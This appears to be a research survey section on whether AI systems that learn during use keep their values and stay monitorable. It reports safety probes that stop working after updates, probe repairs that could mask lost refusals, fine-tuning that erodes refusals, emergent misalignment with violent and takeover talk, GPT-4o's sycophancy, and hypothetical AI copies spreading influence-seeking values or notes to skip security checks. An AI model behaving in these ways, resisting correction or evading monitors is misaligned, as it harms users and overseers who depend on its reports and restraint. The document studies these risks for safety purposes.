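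Where a probe reads may also matter. Duan's probes read the final token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain text. Duan's position was probably more fragile, given the results in *Represented but misread*. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which researchers find the direction associated with refusal. A probe fixed to one layer could then read the wrong place, even if the direction would still work elsewhere.

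A probe's threshold may become unsuitable even when the probe still ranks requests well. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming requests in the base models, and the same probes wrongly flagged 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models. Such errors may not lower AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores and so does not change when every score rises by the same amount.

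A probe's design affects how long it stays reliable as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict a model's performance on standard tests. One type kept an AUC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, while another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes predicted skills, so the result shows only that two probes of the same changing model can lose predictive power at different rates.

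None of these studies followed a model through months of small updates from use, and none used local learning rules. Duan's and Tsatsos's tests also labelled the prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising a harmful request even if the updated model had become willing to answer it.

### Checking mechanisms instead of behaviour

Oxford AIGI proposes going beyond a single probe and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour persist through each update, an approach it calls "differential interpretability". The essay argues that if researchers had identified the 50 features that implement refusal, they could check those instead of sampling from an endless range of prompts. They could run the checks after every batch of updates, and they might find damage before it affected behaviour. The essay also says that the necessary tools do not yet exist.

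The most developed way to find such features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activity pattern as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries correspond to something a person can recognise. Some evidence suggests that a manageable list of features could be enough. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of the features.

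A dictionary made for one version of a model may also fit the next version poorly. Tsatsos describes earlier work in which a dictionary from a base model worked almost as well on its chat version as one made for the chat version. The base dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent of the model's predictive performance, and the chat dictionary preserved 99.01 per cent. For another model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat version's activity poorly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the original dictionary fixed so that any change in its output must come from the model. But a fixed dictionary has the same weakness as a fixed probe. If a feature disappears from its output, the model may have lost the feature or may now represent it in another direction.

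Training can partly preserve a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalised an image-and-text model for adding or removing features during fine-tuning. Its feature overlap with the original model was 0.78, and it adapted partly by giving existing features different weights. This penalty looks less restrictive than keeping whole representations fixed. But a change in weights also made the assistant comply in the last row of the table, so finding the same features does not show that they still have the same effect.

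The main difficulty in monitoring internal mechanisms is deciding which changes matter. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal moved steadily during fine-tuning in all three language models it examined, with the largest shift early in training. Networks can drift without losing a skill, so if every such movement triggered an alarm, operators would soon ignore it. A monitor that tracked a list of 50 old features could also miss a new mechanism that replaced or overrode them, and Tsatsos cites research in which some training methods produced a distinct refusal mechanism. To tell harmless movement from damage, researchers would need to change the features experimentally and see whether refusal changed too. The early warning that Oxford AIGI hopes for is plausible, but researchers would still need behavioural tests to establish what each warning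 meant.

### Recalibrating a monitor

When a probe stops working, the information it used is often still in the model. Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost accuracy in the 42 cases he checked. Retraining a linear probe takes few resources, and Tsatsos says a few hundred labelled examples are enough.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and calculated a map from the new activity to the old. In the two-neuron case, the map would swap the neurons back, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the original probe would work again. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. His criterion was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the most fragile probes recovered almost completely on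 average. The method requires an old checkpoint, which a system that exists only on one piece of hardware might not have.

This repair could also hide a real change. Suppose the two neurons' activity for harmful requests falls from (3, 1) to (2.5, 0) and the assistant stops refusing them. The output of a probe that adds the two values would fall from 4 to 2.5. But a map fitted to the old and new patterns could turn (2.5, 0) back into (3, 1), which would return the probe's output to 4. Duan's tests could not reveal this problem because the labels described the prompts, not the updated model's behaviour. A developer would have to test the behaviour separately before treating the old activity as the correct target.

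Retraining a probe with new labels avoids that mistake only if the labels are right for the updated model. People can label a request as harmful without knowing the model, but a probe for deception needs examples in which the model is deceiving someone, and examples from an older version may no longer qualify. The examples also have to resemble current use. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe requests in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19 to 34 per cent of those in a different collection.

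For a model that changes several times a day, like Composer, the checks would have to be fast and mostly automatic. Duan showed that information available before testing an update could help predict which probes would fail. When only 30 per cent of the cases could be checked, using his predictions to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. He recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning and using such predictions only to decide what to check first.

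## What counts as a change of values

A network's internal activity can change without affecting its behaviour, and its behaviour can change while most of that activity stays the same. Neither change is enough to tell whether the system now favours different outcomes. People use the word "values" for at least three parts of a learning system, and each part can change without the others.

### Three things called values

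Propensities are what a system tends to do in a given kind of situation. Testers can measure them from outside, and an observer may call them values if they last and appear across many situations. Many systems that learn from rewards also learn estimates of how good various outcomes are, and use these estimates to choose between actions. The learning signal, which is the reward or the broadcast term in a three-factor rule, determines which way the estimates and propensities move.

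*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of training on human preferences that contains all three. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between answers. They use its scores to estimate the advantage, which is how much better an answer was than expected. They then use that estimate to update the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Users of the finished product deal only with the policy. Developers using another method, direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so some systems never have a separate estimate to inspect.

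For example, suppose a coding assistant keeps learning during use and often receives a certain kind of doubtful request. It estimates the result of refusing at 0.6 and the result of complying at 0.4. It gives the response with the higher estimate, apart from an occasional random trial of the other one. Whenever it complies, satisfied users supply a reward *r* of 0.8, and the estimate *Q* for complying moves a tenth of the way towards that reward:

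*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1(*r* − *Q*)

After six trials, each with a reward of 0.8, *Q* has risen from 0.4 to 0.59. The assistant still usually refuses, so its propensity has not changed even though its estimate has. The seventh trial, with the same reward, raises *Q* to 0.61, and from then on the assistant usually complies.

The learning signal can also change on its own. If the developers decide that complying should earn −1, the assistant's estimates and behaviour stay the same until the next update. The developers could also change only its propensities, by making random trials more frequent.

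Propensities matter most to someone using the system today. Learned estimates matter for situations nobody has tested, because they can guide choices the system has never made. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the human example of his own desire to visit Paris, which his past behaviour doesn't reveal because he has never been there. The learning signal matters for the future, because it determines how further learning will change the other two.

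### Four test cases

An assistant can learn a fact and act differently without changing its values. Suppose it recommends a software library that it believes has a 1 per cent chance of letting attackers in. It values a safe program at 1 and a compromised one at −1, so the library's expected value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. It prefers this library to a slower one with an expected value of 0.9. Then it learns that the chance is 30 per cent, which lowers the first library's expected value to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant switches to the slower library, although it still values safe and compromised programs as it did before.

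Byrnes separates the two kinds of learning in the same way. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes his picture of the world but not his desires, although the new fact may affect his decisions. Testers with an old checkpoint could use this distinction by putting the new fact in the old version's context window. If the old version then made the same choice as the new one, the fact would probably explain why they had chosen differently before. This test works less well if a network stores beliefs and desires together. Byrnes expects them to be separate structures in a brain-like AI, but he notes that the researcher John Wentworth expects a single structure to contain both.

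A refusal threshold that creeps up or down is a different matter. Let *p* be the assistant's estimate of the chance that a request is malicious, *H* the harm of helping an attacker, and *B* the loss from turning away an honest user. It should refuse when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when *p* is above

*θ* = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If helping an attacker is nine times as bad as turning away an honest user, the threshold *θ* is 0.1. Suppose each update raises it by 0.001. Each update has little effect, but after 100 of them the threshold is 0.2, and the assistant behaves as if helping an attacker were only four times as bad. If the threshold instead fell to 0.05, the assistant would behave as if helping an attacker were 19 times as bad. Both are changes of values in the sense of propensities, even though the second makes the assistant more cautious. But a change in the refusal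 rate alone doesn't show that the threshold has moved. The assistant might have learned that system administrators often use a tool it had associated with attackers, which would lower *p* and leave *θ* unchanged.

In the third case, the internal code drifts but the choices stay the same, as when the two neurons in the earlier example exchanged roles and the assistant kept refusing. Its values did not change in any of the three senses. The mice that kept fearing an odour while its representation drifted may be a biological example.

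The readout can also change while the code stays constant. When the first neuron's weight halved, the assistant began to comply with a request that it represented exactly as before, so its propensities changed without any drift. Representational drift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of values.

Unchanged choices do not show that a system's values, in the sense of learned estimates, have stayed the same. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how a system that behaved well because it valued good behaviour might later behave well only as a means to something else. He compares it to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. Tests of propensities may show no difference until the system has an opportunity to pursue its other goal.

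### Why values might move

Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward deceit and add examples of the conduct they want. An assistant that learns on the job learns mostly from whatever work its users give it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents built from language models, compares this to an extra stage of training in which the objective is to do well at the assigned job. It notes that people whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulating others. Composer's habit of asking a question to avoid writing risky code was a minor example of what can happen when a reward differs from what developers want.

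One remedy the essay considers is to keep training the assistant's character after release, perhaps a little every day. To see how much might be needed in the example of the doubtful request, suppose a share *s* of the updates comes from character training, with a reward of −1 for complying, and the rest come from users, with a reward of 0.8. The estimate for complying then settles around an average of 0.8 − 1.8*s*, which is below 0.6, the estimate for refusing, only if *s* is more than about 11 per cent. Character training that stopped at release would not help for long, because each later update would remove a tenth of its remaining effect. In a large network, lessons from one kind of request may carry over to others, so the necessary share could be smaller or larger.

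An assistant might also change its values by thinking about them. In what Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose supporters start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world, which would serve all three.

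According to Ngo, systematization involves a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving existing values and goals. A simpler value that replaces several old ones can agree with them in nearly every familiar case and still conflict with them elsewhere. For example, an assistant that valued honesty, kindness and usefulness might come to value its users' approval instead. Ordinary tests would show little change, because honest, kind and useful answers usually win approval, but the assistant's answers would differ when a user preferred a comforting lie.

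The continual learning essay suggests several reasons an assistant might question its values, though it is not obvious that it would. Its goals may conflict, or it may meet a situation in which people have no settled preferences for it to follow. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for instance, writes in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful thought. A discovery can also undermine the concepts in which an agent expresses its values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A system that learns could keep such a conclusion after the session ends, whereas a frozen model without memory would lose it.

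Ngo also gives reasons to doubt that systematization would go far. People seldom feel the need to systematize their taste in food, so morality may be an unusual case. AI systems might systematize less than people do, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources but trains only in settings where money is the sole resource may end up valuing money alone. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, which favours conservatism. But Ngo warns that the distance the weights have moved is probably a poor measure of conservatism, because a change could preserve most goals while turning one that the system valued for itself into only a means. He calls his sketch of systematization in AI systems vague, and he supports it mostly by analogy with human moral thinking.

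Values could also spread between copies of a system. For now, chatbots mostly have to influence each other through people. The continual learning essay describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to call them up in new chats and to share the prompts that produce them. Copies with a shared memory could influence each other directly. If one of 1,000 copies saved a note to skip a security check whenever the user was in a hurry, the other 999 might follow it in their next sessions. The essay also reports researcher Alex Mallen's argument that influence-seeking values might spread even if they were rare at first, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason, which other copies lack, to shape what later copies value.

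Much depends on whether the copies share text or weight updates. People can find and delete a note more easily than a change in the weights, but an update that averages the experience of 1,000 copies gives a single odd copy only a thousandth of the influence. Averaging gives no protection if all the copies are under the same pressure, as they would be if users everywhere rewarded compliance. An agent whose personality consists of a few text files could also copy them elsewhere without stealing any weights. The essay nevertheless treats shared memories that people cannot read as the greater danger.

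### Why values might hold

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals from modification unless their designers counteract this tendency. The reason is that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. Byrnes gives the example of a man leading a long disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. If he expects a 60 per cent chance of preventing a war with his present motivation and 10 per cent without it, he will refuse the drug.

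An AI agent could protect its goals without changing its own code by avoiding situations that would reward it for new habits, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He also argues in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* that such an agent would not deceive itself to make its goals easier to reach. Someone who wanted to save the moon from a supervillain, for example, would not make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling.

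This argument depends on the agent caring about the future, foreseeing the change and being able to prevent it. If a provider retrains an assistant overnight, the assistant may be unable to prevent it, and the threshold in the earlier example moved by steps too small to notice. A reader of the moon example objected that people fail to prevent such changes all the time. Omohundro himself allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their goals, and Byrnes points out that people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older. Goal preservation would not necessarily help developers, because a system that had acquired bad values would have the same reason to resist correction.

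Existing values could also affect what a system learns. An honest person who gets away with a lie may feel ashamed and become more careful, while someone else may learn that lying works. An assistant might judge its own conduct and use that judgement as part of its reward, but this protects its values only if the standard it judges by stays fixed. Suppose the reward in the example is the average of the users' reward, 0.8, and the assistant's own current estimate of how good complying is. The estimate still approaches 0.8, but half as fast, and it passes 0.6 after 14 trials instead of seven. If the assistant's judgement of complying stayed fixed at −1, the reward would be −0.1, and the estimate would fall.

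A standard that resists change through experience can also preserve a mistake. Byrnes discusses the fear of spiders, in which the idea of a spider causes so much arousal that even harmless encounters feel bad, so thousands of these encounters may fail to correct the fear.

Byrnes's theory of the brain includes a standard that does not depend on learned values. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and starts life producing useless outputs. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to the theory, describes the Steering Subsystem as mostly hardwired and the source of the rewards that shape learning. Byrnes expects a future brain-like AI to have a similar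 division, in which one algorithm would keep learning about the world and another would keep adjusting the AI's desires to match a reward function written by its programmers.

A fixed reward can repair accidental damage to learned values. If an unrelated update pushes an estimate 0.2 away from the level the reward supports, each later update removes a tenth of the remaining gap, which falls below 0.1 after seven updates. However, the estimate returns to that level even if the programmers made errors in the reward function. Byrnes notes that if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI could get more reward by forcing people to give positive feedback. The AI's desires will fit such errors more closely the longer they keep adjusting to the reward.

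Switching off that adjustment causes a different problem, because an AI's desires would refer to concepts, such as human flourishing, whose meanings would shift as the AI learned more about the world. Byrnes suggests that human compassion avoids both problems to some extent by selectively pausing the adjustment. People learn what compassion involves from others who are physically present and do not unlearn it when those others are absent.

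In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that he had overstated the link between pausing updates and avoiding ruthless behaviour, and that what the reward function points at matters more. He also describes a "value drift dilemma". Programmers who don't lock in any values can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but locking values in prevents moral growth and makes the AI brittle. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards not locking values in, partly because human societies already live that way. He would then rely on the AI's own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, so the limits of the goal-preservation argument apply here too.

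Byrnes also has doubts about an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and wants to follow social norms. It might satisfy both desires by slowly changing the norms until they permitted a future that almost nobody would choose today. He no longer considers this failure unavoidable in principle. He thinks it would depend on the relative strength of the two desires, and he does not know the right balance.

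A reader of his earlier post objected more broadly that much of morality comes from culture, not innate instincts. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day. Innate drives can hardly have changed much in the few centuries since, but people's values have changed a great deal. A fixed signal therefore seems compatible with large changes in learned values.

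### Human values over decades

Surveys of adults give some evidence of how much values change in a system that never stops learning. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed repeated surveys of 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and of a representative sample of the German population. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the activists' data run from 1999 to 2017 and the representative sample's from 1990 to 2016. That paper adds 11 years of data from the Netherlands. Most earlier studies that followed the same adults covered between three months and three years, and most relied on people who were easy to recruit.

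*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study, explains that researchers consider values relatively stable after childhood but open to change. It cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who names three possible causes of change in adults: events that affect a whole society, such as wars and economic crises; physical decline; and personal events, such as becoming a parent or retiring. Schwartz also found that older people tend to put more weight on conservation values, such as security and tradition, and on concern for others, and less on openness to change and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. But these findings come largely from comparing people of different ages at one time, so some of the difference may reflect the period in which each generation grew up.

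In such studies, stability can also mean either that a group's average stays the same or that its members keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose three people rate the importance of tradition at 3, 4 and 5, and ten years later at 4, 5 and 6. The average has risen by one point, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1 because everyone has kept the same relative position. If the later ratings are instead 5, 4 and 3, the average is unchanged but the correlation is −1. The average can therefore stay the same while individuals change a lot. The same could happen with many copies of an AI system that learn separately. A safety assurance usually concerns a particular system, so a stable average across copies would not be enough to support it.

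The comparison with people fails in several ways. Human values change more slowly in adulthood than in youth, but an AI system's learning rate stays the same unless its designers lower it or the system loses plasticity. People are born with drives they cannot easily replace, whereas a company can rewrite a reward function in an afternoon. The amount of experience also differs. A person who handled one request every second, without sleeping, would need more than 12 years to get through the requests that Cursor's Tab model handles in a day.

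People also live among others of roughly equal power, who can notice misconduct and object to it. Byrnes considers, without fully accepting, the possibility that human decency depends partly on this. If it does, it might not last in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. Finally, value surveys usually record what people say they consider important. Someone who rates honesty highly may still lie when the gain is large enough, and a safety assurance has to cover such rare cases.

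## Evidence that later training changes a model's dispositions

Researchers can question a language model about its values after every few hundred steps of training, whereas surveys of people's values are repeated only every few years. Several teams have done this while further training models that already had safety training or had picked up opinions at an earlier stage. They measured propensities, the first of the three senses of values. Some models hardly changed, while others began to endorse violence, and much of the difference is due to the training data.

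### When a model's stances form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions language models take on contested subjects. They trained four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at regular points in training, asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. If the average probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over a stage of training, the drift is 0.15.

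The models' stances moved quickly in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 and neared its peak within the first 9 per cent of the steps. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral score rose by only 0.01 and support rose by 0.15. The models largely copied the stances in their data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. People use both collections to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions.

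The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is a better test of whether existing values persist. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, and most of the shifts they list for three topics were 0.13 or less. But the increases in support on climate change were not negligible, at 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another.

The researchers suspected that the stances held because the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same position and differ mainly in style, so they wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimisation produced a reported shift of 0.53 towards support on immigration. A related method, which stops favouring the preferred answer further once it is ahead by a set margin, produced a shift of 0.15. Proximal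 policy optimisation produced none, probably because it penalises movement away from the earlier model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. The stances therefore seem to have been stable because of the data and the penalty. Feedback from users who consistently preferred one position would resemble the new pairs more than the standard ones.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one team removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 adversarial examples, and others partly removed models' safeguards using harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found similar damage after training on mathematics, sentiment analysis and code, and treats it as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

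If that is right, methods that protect old skills should also protect refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using three assistants of 4 to 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. They trained each one in turn on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Before this training, the rate was about 2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 3 per cent for Llama 3.1. The table shows averages over the four stages.

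| Training method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Examples with low gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The last two methods filter the training data. An example's gradient shows how far training on it would move the weights, and is large when the target differs greatly from what the model would have written. Many high-gradient examples were short-answer questions, where the model tends to write a paragraph and the target is a word or two. Training on such examples moved a model's outputs back towards those of the pretrained model before safety training. Bach and colleagues therefore kept only the examples closest to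 the median gradient. Training on low-gradient examples instead preserved refusals better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, worked much less well, lowering Qwen2.5's attack success rate only to 31.2 per cent. Which examples a model learns from appears to matter more than the size of its largest updates. Results also varied a lot between stages, particularly for Llama 3.1, so a model with an acceptable average may have been much less safe after one of the four tasks.

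*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about filtering. It measured conflict by the direction of the gradients, not their size, and adjusted all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless examples. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time after training on random examples and 54.2 per cent after training on the least conflicting ones. The rate stayed above 52 per cent whichever method the researchers had used for the original safety training. Careful selection reduced the damage, but harmless training of any kind still caused a good deal of it.

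If an assistant learns from its users, filtering out high-gradient examples would also tend to remove the users' corrections. A correction is useful because it differs from what the assistant would have said, and that difference will often give it a high gradient. Bach and colleagues' method also increases computation by 51 per cent.

### Broad changes from narrow data

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. When asked unrelated questions, the model then sometimes talked about harming people and taking over the world, while a version trained on secure code did not. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected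 because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 examples of code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the sentence with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the two versions of each model to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

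The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs. On the ten-point scale, the gaps were 3.1 to 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.0 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Three other open models showed the effect in one run, and seven showed it in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters. Cursor's Composer 2.5 does too, but nobody has reported the effect in it.

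Smaller models can still become misaligned if the training data are closer to open misconduct. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then shifted the trained model's activations along a direction that represented honesty in the original version. This raised the honesty score above its original level and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Because the old direction still worked, at least one internal concept seems to have stayed in place even though the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

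In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93 per cent of the skill but was not yet significantly more misaligned than the secure version. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment while preserving at least nine-tenths of the skill. But stopping early is possible only if training has an end. An assistant that kept learning from the same kind of work long after mastering it would resemble the models in the later steps of these runs.

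It is harder to tell whether a remedy has removed the misalignment or only hidden it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several attempts. Three mitigations used in practice lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but the models still gave them in particular contexts, including in response to some entirely harmless prompts. Early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another. Schreiber and Goldstein found that a version of Qwen3-235B whose training they had stopped early still behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

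Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the reported recoveries are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, the model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden turns in the trained weights did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour, which suggests that misalignment may be hard to detect from the weights alone.

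Rao and colleagues also found that a standard test of harmful requests barely detected the change, because their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but responded to harmful ones largely as before. A developer who retested only refusals after each update could therefore miss emergent misalignment entirely. Bach and colleagues measured the opposite problem.

Why such narrow training has such broad effects is still unclear. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations each rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted a model's activity in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. This looks like interference through overlapping representations. They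 could also use a model's activity before the training to predict its scores on individual questions afterwards. If that works more widely, testers could estimate, before a system starts learning, which dispositions are most likely to change.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day.

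The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose an honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while flattery scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the criticism scores higher overall, by about 0.73 to 0.60. If a second change raises their share to a half, flattery scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, a reversal that testing each change separately would not have revealed.

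When OpenAI tested the combined update, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. User approval was a poor check because part of the training had rewarded that approval.

The second case was harmless but lasted longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage the playful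 style had scored answers with creature words above those without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the models' answers as training examples, which passed the habit on. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

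In both cases, OpenAI changed the model in separate rounds of training, not through continuous learning from conversations. OpenAI did not say in its account that the GPT-4o update started from the previous version's weights. But the causes of these changes would also be present in a system that learned during use, because users would provide much of its reward and its own answers would influence what it learned next.

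Google DeepMind reports that filtering examples of unwanted behaviour out of supervised training data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it studied in Gemini included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

### Training that preserved or strengthened dispositions

Other results show much more stability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied supervised fine-tuning to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The later stages had apparently left most safety-related behaviour as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The team had expected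 otherwise, and it limits the claim to Gemini. The result also covers only training stages that the developer designed, with data that it selected.

This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised training largely sets a model's stances, and with Elcock and colleagues' study, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming changed behaviour much less than supervised fine-tuning did. An assistant that learned only through rewards might therefore change less than one that imitated examples from its users. But rewards can still spread a habit, as happened with the goblins, especially if the model's answers become examples for later training.

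Further training can also strengthen chosen values. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, and then on invented conversations in which it displayed them. Training on the conversations was effective, and the traits held in situations unlike those in the training data. This result is encouraging for continuing to train an assistant's character after release, but it shows the same tendency to generalise that made training on insecure code so damaging. According to the persona study, neither of two replication efforts it reviewed found a model that became more aligned after narrow fine-tuning, so improvement of this kind probably has to be deliberate.

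### What carries over to local learning in use

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that safeguards would erode in systems that update their weights during use, and they treat one-off fine-tuning as the nearest existing evidence. All of that evidence comes from networks trained by backpropagation, mostly in separate runs on chosen data. It includes no direct test on a large, locally trained system, and the locally trained networks described earlier are not assistants with safety training. Any comparison therefore depends on reasoning about how one-off fine-tuning by backpropagation differs from local learning during use.

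| | Fine-tuning experiments | Local learning in use | Expected effect on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
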